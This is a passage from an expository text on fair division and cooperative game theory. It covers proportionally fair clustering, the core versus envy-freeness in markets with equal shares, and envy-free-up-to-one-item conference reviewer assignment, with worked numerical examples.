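Under average loss, the same algorithm guarantees only a factor of 2⌈n/k⌉ − 3, where ⌈n/k⌉ is n/k rounded up. The factor is 3 for groups of three and 17 for groups of ten. One distant person in the entitled set keeps Cat's maximum loss high, but her average loss can still be low if everyone else in the set lives near her.

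For example, suppose twenty people form two groups. Bea stands at 0, eight people at −100, Cat at 100, seven of Cat's friends at 105, two more people at 210, and one person very far away. Bea's circle reaches the eight people and Cat at radius 100, just before any other circle holds ten. This puts Cat in a group with eight people who are 200 away from her. If she left with her seven friends and the two people at 210, her maximum loss would fall only from 200 to 110, but her average loss would fall by a factor of 6.7. The other nine would also gain, because they would no longer be grouped with the person far away.

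Caragiannis and colleagues show that a constant factor is possible under average loss if only larger sets may leave. Suppose a set needs twice as many people to leave as before. Fewer than ⌈n/k⌉ of its members can be closer to Cat than r, so more than half are at least r away. Her average loss in the set is therefore more than r/2. In her present group it is less than 2r, so leaving can't cut her loss to a quarter of what it is now.

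### When the core is empty

If the entitlement is two people, Greedy Capture always finds a core division under either loss. It pairs the closest people first, as the procedure for people with mutual values does.

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the core is also never empty under maximum loss when everyone stands on a line. One way to find a core division is to group the ⌈n/k⌉ neighbours who take up the shortest stretch of line, then repeat with the people who remain. In the example with six people, the first group is Cat, Dee and Eve.

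Suppose an entitled set wants to leave, and consider the first group in which the procedure placed one of its members. The set is at least as long on the line as that group. If the group includes a person at either end of the set, she would not gain by leaving, because her loss in the set would be the set's whole length. If it includes neither, the group lies strictly between the two ends, so any member of the set who is in the group would not gain either, because she is further from one of those ends than from anyone in her group.

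This argument fails for average loss, where the core can be empty even on a line. For distances in general, Caragiannis and colleagues found that no algorithm can guarantee a factor below about 1.366 under average loss.

They left open whether the core can be empty under maximum loss. Bredereck, Deltl and colleagues (2025), in *The Core in Max-Loss Non-Centroid Clustering Can Be Empty*, showed that it can, for any number of groups from three upwards. Their smallest example has nine people and three groups, so any three people may leave. Two people live at place X, one at Y and two at Z. The others are a, b, c and w, and w lives very far from everybody. Five trios matter:

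| Trio | Maximum loss | Who would do better in the next trio |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and the person at Y | 1 for a, 2 for the others | b |
| b and the two at Z | 1.74 | the two at Z |
| c and the two at Z | 1.52 | c |
| c and the two at X | 1.32 | the two at X |
| a and the two at X | 1.15 | a, who would get 1 in the first trio |

At most two of these trios can form at once, which leaves w with two other people. One of the remaining trios can then always break away, because each of its members either prefers it to their present trio or is stuck with w. For example, if a and b form a trio with the person at Y, and c forms one with the two people at Z, then the two at X are left with w. Since c would rather be with the two at X, those three can break away. Bredereck and colleagues check the other possible divisions and find a blocking trio each time.

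Each step down the table reduces the loss by the same factor, 2^(1/5), or about 1.149. Five such steps halve the loss, from 2 to 1, and a's position between b and Y completes the cycle, since a trio that gives its outer members a loss of 2 gives her a loss of only 1. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a factor below 1.149. A computer search also found nine points in an ordinary plane for which no division achieves a factor below 1.138. The best known guarantee under maximum loss is still 2, so the best possible factor lies between 1.149 and 2.

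### Fully justified representation

Caragiannis and colleagues also study a weaker guarantee, *fully justified representation* (FJR), which comes from research on elected committees. An entitled set has a valid complaint only if leaving would give every member a lower loss than its best-off member has now. In the α version, the new losses must be lower even when multiplied by α.

The example of four people with losses of 1, 100 and 10,000 shows the difference. When persons 1 and 2 share a group, persons 2 and 3 can leave together and each cut their loss by a factor of 100. But person 3's new loss would be 100, the same as person 2's present loss, so they have no complaint under FJR.

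A division that satisfies FJR exactly always exists, whatever the losses are. A procedure finds one by repeatedly choosing, from the people not yet in a group, the set of ⌈n/k⌉ or more whose worst-off member has the smallest loss, and making that set a group. Suppose an entitled set complains, and let Cat be its first member to join a group. The procedure could have chosen the complaining set instead of Cat's group, so somebody in the complaining set would have at least as large a loss there as the worst-off member of Cat's group. That loss is at least as large as Cat's, so the complaint fails.

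Choosing such a set is NP-hard, but Greedy Capture is fast and comes within a factor of 2 under maximum loss and 4 under average loss. Unlike the factor for the core, the factor of 4 does not grow with the size of the groups. Some member of the entitled set, say Dee, is at least r away from Cat. Every member's distances from Cat and Dee then add up to at least r, so either Cat or Dee has an average loss of at least r/2 in the set. Cat's present loss is less than 2r, so it is less than four times that average. Under FJR, Dee's high loss in the set weakens the complaint, while under the core it matters only whether Dee would be better off than she is now.

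### Groups with a centre

The entitlement and Greedy Capture both come from a 2019 paper by Chen and co-authors on a different problem, choosing k places for facilities such as parks. Each person cares only about her distance from the nearest facility, and n/k people may demand a new one if it would be closer to each of them than any existing one. In this version, a circle keeps capturing people after its group has formed, because newcomers don't harm those already using a park. People may also switch to a closer park at the end. When people care about their companions, late additions and switches would make others worse off.

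The guarantee for centres is a factor of 1 + √2, or about 2.41. *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering* (2026) shows that no algorithm can guarantee a factor below 2.1508 in general. If a facility can be placed wherever a person lives, the best possible factor is 2, as Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026) proved in *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space*. Their proof, which ChatGPT-5.6 Sol generated, uses Scarf's balancedness condition to show that a core choice exists if facilities can be split into fractions. Rounding the fractions to whole facilities then introduces the factor of 2.

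Cookson, Shah and Yu (2026), in *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering*, consider people who care about both their group's centre and their companions, such as students who mind which topic their group gets and who is in it. If a person's loss is her distance from the centre plus her distance from her farthest companion, a division in the 3-core always exists, and a fast algorithm finds one in roughly the 6.46-core. But in some cases, no division comes within any fixed factor of both the core for centres and the core for companions.

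The same entitlement defines the core when n voters elect a committee of k members, where any group of n/k voters can claim one seat. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) proved in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* that this core is never empty when voters only approve or disapprove of each candidate.

### Tests on data

Caragiannis and colleagues compared Greedy Capture with two standard methods, k-means++ and k-medoids, on three public datasets: census records, medical data on diabetes, and measurements of 150 iris flowers. The standard methods minimise total distance or total squared distance, much as conference software maximises total similarity. Greedy Capture was considerably fairer and did only a little worse on the totals that the other methods try to minimise.

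Cookson, Shah and Yu repeated the comparison on the same data with losses that combine centres and companions. In each of 40 trials, they drew 100 records at random from the two larger datasets, one of which has 48,842 people, and used all the flowers. They tried 5 to 25 groups with equal weight on the two concerns, and weights from 0.1 to 0.9 with 15 groups. Greedy Capture, with a centre added to each group, came very close to satisfying the core and FJR exactly, much closer than its proven factors guarantee. The standard methods clearly violated both, and the violations grew with the number of groups.

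The samples were small, as in the reviewing tests, because searching for blocking sets takes a lot of computation. With 100 records and 25 groups, any four records count as an entitled set. The distances came from recorded features such as age and working hours, and nobody asked the people in the census whether they would want similar companions. The results show that the bad cases for Greedy Capture are rare in data of this kind, but not how many real people would want to leave.

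### Friends in equal groups

Some organisers need groups of equal size, for example to fill the tables at a banquet. *Improved Fair Graph Partitions* (Shah and Viswanathan, 2026) studies this problem when friendship is mutual and each person wants as many friends as possible in their own group. With n people and k groups, only a set of exactly n/k people, rounded up or down, may leave to form its own group.

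With two groups, it is still unknown whether the core can be empty. But the equal split that separates the fewest pairs of friends is always in the 2-core, meaning that no half of the people could leave and form a group in which each of them has more than twice as many friends as before. To see why, suppose some half could. To more than double her number of friends, each member would have to gain more friends than her present number plus the number she would leave behind. Her present friends include those she would leave behind, so she would gain more than twice as many friends as she lost. Adding up these gains and losses over all members counts each gained friendship twice, because both friends are in the new group, and each lost friendship once. The new group would therefore bring together more pairs of friends than it separated. The new split would then separate fewer pairs than the old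 one, which is impossible because the old split separates the fewest.

Finding the split with the fewest separated pairs can take a very long time, but Shah and Viswanathan give a fast algorithm that uses a different method to find a division in the 2-core. They also prove that a division in the 1.52-core exists whenever there are at least 240 people. The split with the fewest separated pairs is not always in the 1.52-core, because sometimes half the people could leave and each have about 1.56 times as many friends in their group. The guarantees are much weaker for more than two groups. Under the best earlier result for k groups, members of a departing set could still each have up to k times as many friends, plus another k − 1.

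## Equal shares and envy

The entitlements in the last section give every set of people a claim in proportion to its size, so nobody's claim depends on what she brought. Much research on fair division also starts from equal claims. Its best-known test is envy-freeness, which requires that nobody prefer another participant's bundle to her own. Duncan Foley made the test known in 1967, although Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, notes that Jan Tinbergen had described it in 1953, after conversations with the physicist Ehrenfest. Ann envies Bea in this sense if she would rather have Bea's bundle, even if she is glad that Bea is doing well.

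The core does not imply envy-freeness, even though it covers every group and envy-freeness compares only individuals. With twenty people, there are only 380 comparisons to make for envy, far fewer than the number of groups that could block. The core also rules out some waste, since all the participants together can block. Envy-freeness does not, because nobody envies anybody if an organiser throws all the objects away.

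The core compares a person's bundle with what she could get by leaving with a group that uses only its own endowments, while envy-freeness compares it with what others received. In general, an assignment can pass either test and fail the other.

### Neither requirement implies the other

If two people each own a house and both prefer the first owner's house, the only core assignment leaves them where they are, and the second owner envies the first. A swap would make the first owner envy the second, so every assignment that houses both of them involves envy.

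Now suppose two people have two objects each. Person 1 holds a and b, person 2 holds c and d, and their values are additive:

| | a | b | c | d | Own bundle | The other's bundle | After swapping a for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Person 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Neither agent envies the other, but both would gain by swapping a for c, so together they block the allocation. Who brought which object doesn't matter, because the two of them together own all four.

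An assignment can be envy-free and waste nothing yet still be outside the core. If two people with the same tastes bring three loaves and one loaf, giving each of them two loaves meets both conditions, but the person who brought three would rather keep them.

### One object each

If everyone receives exactly one object and no object is left over, an envy-free assignment is always in the core. Someone who envies nobody likes her own object at least as much as anyone else's. Since every object belongs to someone, she has her favourite, or one of her favourites if there are ties. No group can give any of its members something better, so no group can block. For the same reason, the assignment is also in the strict core.

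An allocation without envy can still be blocked if some object is left unassigned. Suppose person 1 brings houses 1 and 3 and likes house 3 best, but receives house 1. Person 2 receives house 2, and house 3 stays empty. Each prefers her house to the other's, so nobody is envious, but person 1 can block by moving into house 3.

The converse does not hold. In the four-owner market where TTC gave house 4 to a, house 3 to b, house 2 to c and house 1 to d, owner a envies both b and c, and d envies c. With strict rankings, an owner under TTC can envy only those who left in earlier rounds, because everyone gets her favourite among the houses still available.

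Liu and Zeng (2026), in *Equity in Obviously Strategy-Proof Exchange*, argue that this outcome is fair in a different sense, because it rewards people whose houses others want. They set aside anyone who likes her own house best, repeat this with the rest, and call a remaining owner *acclaimed* if her house is somebody else's favourite among those left. Their strongest requirement is that an acclaimed owner gets a house she likes at least as much as the houses of the people who want hers. TTC always meets it. In the four-owner market, b and c are the acclaimed owners, and both get their first choice. Liu and Zeng trace the idea to Aristotle's view that a just distribution follows merit. But owning a popular house may be luck, and someone who thinks so has no reason to accept the envy of a and d as fair.

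The core also allows a kind of envy that is harder to defend. In Shapley and Scarf's three-owner example, owners 1 and 2 swap houses in one core assignment, while owner 3 keeps her own. Owners 1 and 3 then envy each other, but they cannot block the assignment without owner 2.

The strict core rules out circles of envy wherever people can take over each other's bundles. If Ann envies Bea, Bea envies Cat and Cat envies Ann, they could pass their bundles round the circle. All three would gain and nobody else would lose, so everyone together would have a valid objection under the strict core. Since envy cannot run in a circle, at least one person envies nobody, and at least one person is envied by nobody. Thomson credits this observation to Hal Varian and to Allan Feldman and Alan Kirman, who published it separately in 1974.

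### Two people with equal shares

Rice and beans, unlike houses, can be divided equally. If everyone starts with the same amount of each good, nobody's endowment gives her an advantage, and the core comes much closer to envy-freeness.

With two people, the core then excludes envy if preferences are *strictly convex*. This means that if someone likes bundle y at least as much as a different bundle x, she strictly prefers any mixture of the two to x. Let W be the total supply, so that each person starts with W/2, and let x₁ and x₂ be the bundles they receive, with x₁ + x₂ = W. Suppose person 1 envies person 2, so she prefers x₂ to x₁. By strict convexity, she also prefers the half-and-half mixture to x₁. But

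½x₁ + ½x₂ = ½W,

which is exactly the share she started with. She would therefore block by keeping it. The same argument applies to person 2, so a core assignment contains no envy.

Even here, an envy-free assignment without waste may lie outside the core. Suppose Dee and Eve share 56 kilos of rice and 56 kilos of beans. Dee ranks bundles by rice × beans, and Eve, who cares more about beans, ranks them by rice × beans³. Dee gets 36 kilos of rice and 21 of beans, and Eve gets the rest.

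| Bundle | Dee's score | Eve's score |
|---|---|---|
| Dee's: 36 rice, 21 beans | 756 | 333,396 |
| Eve's: 20 rice, 35 beans | 700 | 857,500 |
| Equal share: 28 of each | 784 | 614,656 |

Neither envies the other. Both would exchange about 1.7 kilos of rice for a kilo of beans, so no further trade could help them both and nothing is wasted. Still, Dee would rather have kept her equal share. For two people with equal shares, the core is therefore a stronger requirement than having no envy and no waste.

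### Three people

With three or more people, however, an assignment can be in the core from equal shares and still involve envy, as Feldman and Kirman showed in 1974. Thomson says that this is usually the case.

For example, suppose Ann, Bea and Cat each start with 100 kilos of rice and 100 kilos of beans. Ann cares only about rice, while Bea and Cat rank bundles by the product of the two amounts.

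| | Receives | Score with her equal share | Score now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 150 rice | 100 | 150 |
| Bea | 78 rice, 156 beans | 10,000 | 12,168 |
| Cat | 72 rice, 144 beans | 10,000 | 10,368 |

Cat envies Bea, who got more of both goods although they have the same tastes and the same starting share. Yet no group can block:

- Everyone is better off than with her own share, so nobody leaves alone.
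- If Ann leaves with either of the others, she needs more than 150 of their 200 kilos of rice to gain. This leaves her partner with less than 50 kilos of rice and at most 200 of beans, a score below 10,000.
- If Bea and Cat leave together, they have 200 kilos of each good, so their two bundles average 100 of each. If both scored more than 10,000, convexity means that the average bundle would too, but it scores exactly 10,000.
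- If all three try to improve the assignment, Ann needs more rice, which leaves less for Bea and Cat. They already hold rice and beans in the same proportion, one to two, so they cannot both gain from what remains.

Ann's indifference to beans only keeps the arithmetic simple. A slight taste for beans would change the numbers but not the envy.

The proof for two people fails here because the average of Bea's and Cat's bundles is no longer an equal share. The average is 75 kilos of rice and 150 of beans, which they can have only because Ann trades with them. Cat would like to offer Ann a better deal and leave Bea out of the trade, but Ann needs both of them to get 150 kilos of rice.

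### Larger markets

Now suppose doubles of Ann, Bea and Cat join the market, and each double gets the same bundle as the original. Ann can then leave with Cat and Cat's double. Together the three own 300 kilos of each good, so Ann can have 152 kilos of rice, and the other two can each have 74 kilos of rice and 150 of beans. Ann gains 2 kilos, and the others' scores each rise from 10,368 to 11,100. Cat no longer needs Bea, because Cat's double can take Bea's place.

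A similar argument shows that, with strictly convex preferences, a core assignment must treat doubles equally well. If some pair is treated unequally, take the worse-off member of each pair, or either member if they are equally well off. This group owns half of everything, so it can give each member the average of what she and her double received. By convexity, nobody in the group loses and someone gains. She can share a little of her gain with the others, so the group blocks the assignment. Thomson reports a 1991 theorem by Van Kolpin that, with strictly convex preferences, replicating a market at least twice eliminates all envy from the core with equal shares, including envy between people with different tastes.

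As the market grows further, the core shrinks towards the *equal-income market outcomes*. In these outcomes, each good has a price, and each person has a budget worth an equal share of the goods and buys the best bundle she can afford. If rice costs 2 a kilo and beans cost 1, the shares of Ann, Bea and Cat are worth 300 each. Ann buys 150 kilos of rice, and Bea and Cat each buy 75 kilos of rice and 150 of beans, which uses up the supply. At these prices, Bea's bundle in the assignment with envy would cost 312 and Cat's 288.

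Such an outcome contains no envy, because everyone could have bought anyone else's bundle. It is also in the core, because a group could make all its members better off only with bundles that cost more than 300 each, and its shares are worth only 300 per member. Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved in 1963 that as more identical copies of each trader are added, every assignment that is not a market outcome is eventually blocked by some group. In 1964, Robert Aumann modelled a market with a continuum of traders, each too small to matter alone, and found that the core and the market outcomes are the same.

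Adding doubles does not shrink the set of envy-free assignments without waste in this way, because it creates no new bundles to envy. The assignment to Dee and Eve stays envy-free however many doubles they have. Varian proved in 1976 that, under some technical conditions, the set shrinks to the market outcomes when tastes vary smoothly across a continuum of people. Without such variety, the core is the stronger requirement in large markets with equal shares.

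Donnini and Pesce (2021), in *Fairness and Formation Rules of Coalitions*, discuss a stricter test that Lin Zhou introduced in 1992, which requires that nobody prefer the average bundle of any group of other people to her own. With a continuum of people and equal shares, the assignments that pass this test and waste nothing are again the market outcomes, which make up the core.

These results require competition. If a few traders are large enough to influence the market on their own, the core may contain allocations that are not market outcomes. Donnini and Pesce cite two conditions, either of which prevents this. The first is that there are at least two large traders, all with the same tastes and endowments. The second is that each large trader competes with many small traders of the same type.

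Adding doubles does not remove envy from the two-house market, because the endowments remain unequal. Owners of the worse kind of house will envy owners of the better kind, however many of each there are.

### Envy between people who start alike

When people start with different endowments, even market trade can produce envy. In an example from Hervés-Beloso, Khan and Moreno-Garcia (2025), *On No-Envy and Fair Allocations in General Equilibrium Theory*, two people have the same tastes, but one starts with two units of the first good and one of the second, and the other starts with one unit of each. At market prices, the richer person ends up with more of both goods, and the poorer one envies her. Hervés-Beloso and colleagues do not consider this a defect of the trade, because they count envy as justified only between people with equal endowments. They define the *envy-free core* as the set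 of core assignments without justified envy.

Ruling out justified envy excludes some core assignments. In their example, three people all value x units of one good and y of another at √x + √y. Person 1 brings 8 units of the second good, and persons 2 and 3 bring 4 units of the first good each. One core assignment gives them 5.5, 1.5 and 1 units of each good respectively. Person 3's envy of person 2 is justified because they brought the same goods, so the assignment is not in the envy-free core.

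The restriction is also sensitive to tiny differences in endowments. If persons 2 and 3 had brought 4.1 and 3.9 units instead, nobody would have had the same endowment as anyone else, so person 3's complaint would not count and the same assignment would be in the envy-free core.

In 1975, Jean Gabszewicz proposed a stricter test that compares trades instead of endowments. No group may prefer a separate group's trade to its own. Person 2 gives up 2.6 units of the first good for 1.5 of the second. If person 3 made the same trade, she would have 1.3 and 1.5 units instead of 1 of each, so she still has a complaint. Every assignment that passes this test is in the envy-free core, and market outcomes always pass it.

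### Envy between groups

With equal shares, it is possible to strengthen envy-freeness so that it does imply the core. Let group A receive what group B received, scaled to the size of A. Group A envies B if its members could divide this among themselves so that at least one of them is better off than now and none is worse off. Formally, with xⱼ for present bundles and yᵢ for new ones, A has enough if

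Σ yᵢ over A = (|A| / |B|) × Σ xⱼ over B.

An assignment is *group envy-free* if no group envies another in this sense. Groups may overlap, and each can be any size. Three choices of A and B show how much this covers:

- If A and B are single people, group envy-freeness reduces to ordinary envy-freeness.
- If A and B both consist of everyone, it rules out waste, because no other division of the same goods can help someone without hurting anyone else.
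- If B is everyone and A is any group, the scaled total is |A| equal shares, which is exactly what A would own if it left. No group can then gain by leaving, so the assignment is in the strict core, and hence in the core.

The division between Dee and Eve fails because Dee prefers an equal share, half of their combined total, to her own bundle. Dee, as a group of one, therefore envies the group made up of both of them.

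Equal-income market outcomes are always group envy-free. If a group A could divide another group's total, scaled to A's size, so that some members were better off and none were worse off, those who were better off would have bundles that cost more than their incomes, and the rest would have bundles that cost at least their incomes. But the scaled total costs exactly as much as A's combined incomes, so it cannot cover all these bundles. Thomson reports that if a market of n people is replicated at least 3n − 1 times and preferences are strictly convex, every core assignment from equal shares is also group envy-free.

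Varian's 1974 definition compares only groups of the same size, so it avoids scaling, which makes no sense for houses. But a small group then cannot compare itself with everyone, so the argument for the core no longer applies.

### Reviewers up to one item

Envy-freeness is often impossible with indivisible objects, so researchers usually weaken it. *I Will Have Order! Optimizing Orders for Fair Reviewer Assignment* (Payan and Zick, 2022) applies a weaker version to conference reviewing. The participants are the submitted papers, and the reviewers are objects that several papers can share. A paper's value for a set of reviewers is the sum of their similarity scores. An assignment is *envy-free up to one item* (EF1) if, whenever a paper would score higher with another paper's reviewers, removing one of those reviewers eliminates the advantage.

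For ordinary objects, a simple way to achieve this is to let participants take turns choosing one object each, always in the same order. Suppose Ann chooses before Bea. Ann never envies Bea, because she chooses first in each round. Bea may envy Ann, but only because of Ann's first choice. If we ignore that choice, Bea likes her own objects at least as much as Ann's, because she made each of her choices before Ann's next one.

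The argument fails for reviewers, because a paper cannot have the same reviewer twice. If one reviewer is far better for a paper than all the others, the paper can get her only once and its other reviewers will be much worse, while another paper may still get her. Payan and Zick's algorithm, *Reviewer Round Robin*, therefore skips any choice that would break EF1 and tries the next-best reviewer. Its result is always EF1, but some papers may end up with too few reviewers. The algorithm is guaranteed to give every paper enough reviewers if there are at least as many reviewers as reviews to be done. AAAI 2026 had only about 10% more reviewers than papers, so it would not meet this condition even with two reviews per paper.

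The order in which papers get reviewers can greatly change the total score. Suppose paper A scores 5 with either of two reviewers, and paper B scores 10 with the first reviewer and 0 with the second. If A goes first and gets the first reviewer, the total is 5. If B goes first, the total is 15. Payan and Zick build the order one paper at a time, always adding the paper that raises the total most.

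Payan and Zick tested their method on data from three conferences. On both CVPR datasets, every standard method they compared it with violated EF1. These included TPMS and PR4A, which also left blocking groups in the tests by Aziz and colleagues. PR4A had a slightly higher total score than Payan and Zick's method and did better on other measures of fairness across the whole conference.

EF1 does not protect groups. If each paper has only one reviewer, removing that reviewer leaves nothing to envy, so every assignment is EF1. EF1 can also fail groups when papers have more reviewers. Suppose eight authors, four in each of two fields, write one paper each and do three reviews each. A reviewer adds 1 to a paper's score if they are from its field and 0 otherwise. Let every paper have one reviewer from its own field and two from the other, for a score of 1. With any other paper's reviewers, it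 would score at most 2, and at most 1 after removing a reviewer from its own field. The assignment is EF1, but the four authors in either field could leave, review each other's papers and raise every score from 1 to 3.

Sometimes no assignment is both EF1 and in the core. Suppose four of the eight authors are experts, whose reviews are worth 1 to any paper but their own, and the other four authors' reviews are worth 0. The experts can leave and get three expert reviews each, so in a core assignment at least one of them must already have three. EF1 then requires at least two expert reviews for each of the four non-experts' papers. Together these use at least 11 of the 12 reviews the experts can do, which leaves at most one for the other three experts' papers, so at least two of those papers get no expert review. Each of them would score 2 with the reviewers of the paper that has three experts,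 because one of those reviewers is its own author. It would still score at least 1 after losing any one of them, so the assignment is not EF1.

The core and EF1 differ on who has a claim to the experts' time. Under the core, the experts own it and can withhold it from anyone who offers nothing in return, while under EF1 it belongs to the conference and every paper has an equal claim to it, whoever wrote it. This makes EF1 easier to apply to papers with several authors and to reviewers who have submitted nothing, which don't fit the core model of Aziz and colleagues, but it gives the four experts no reason to stay.
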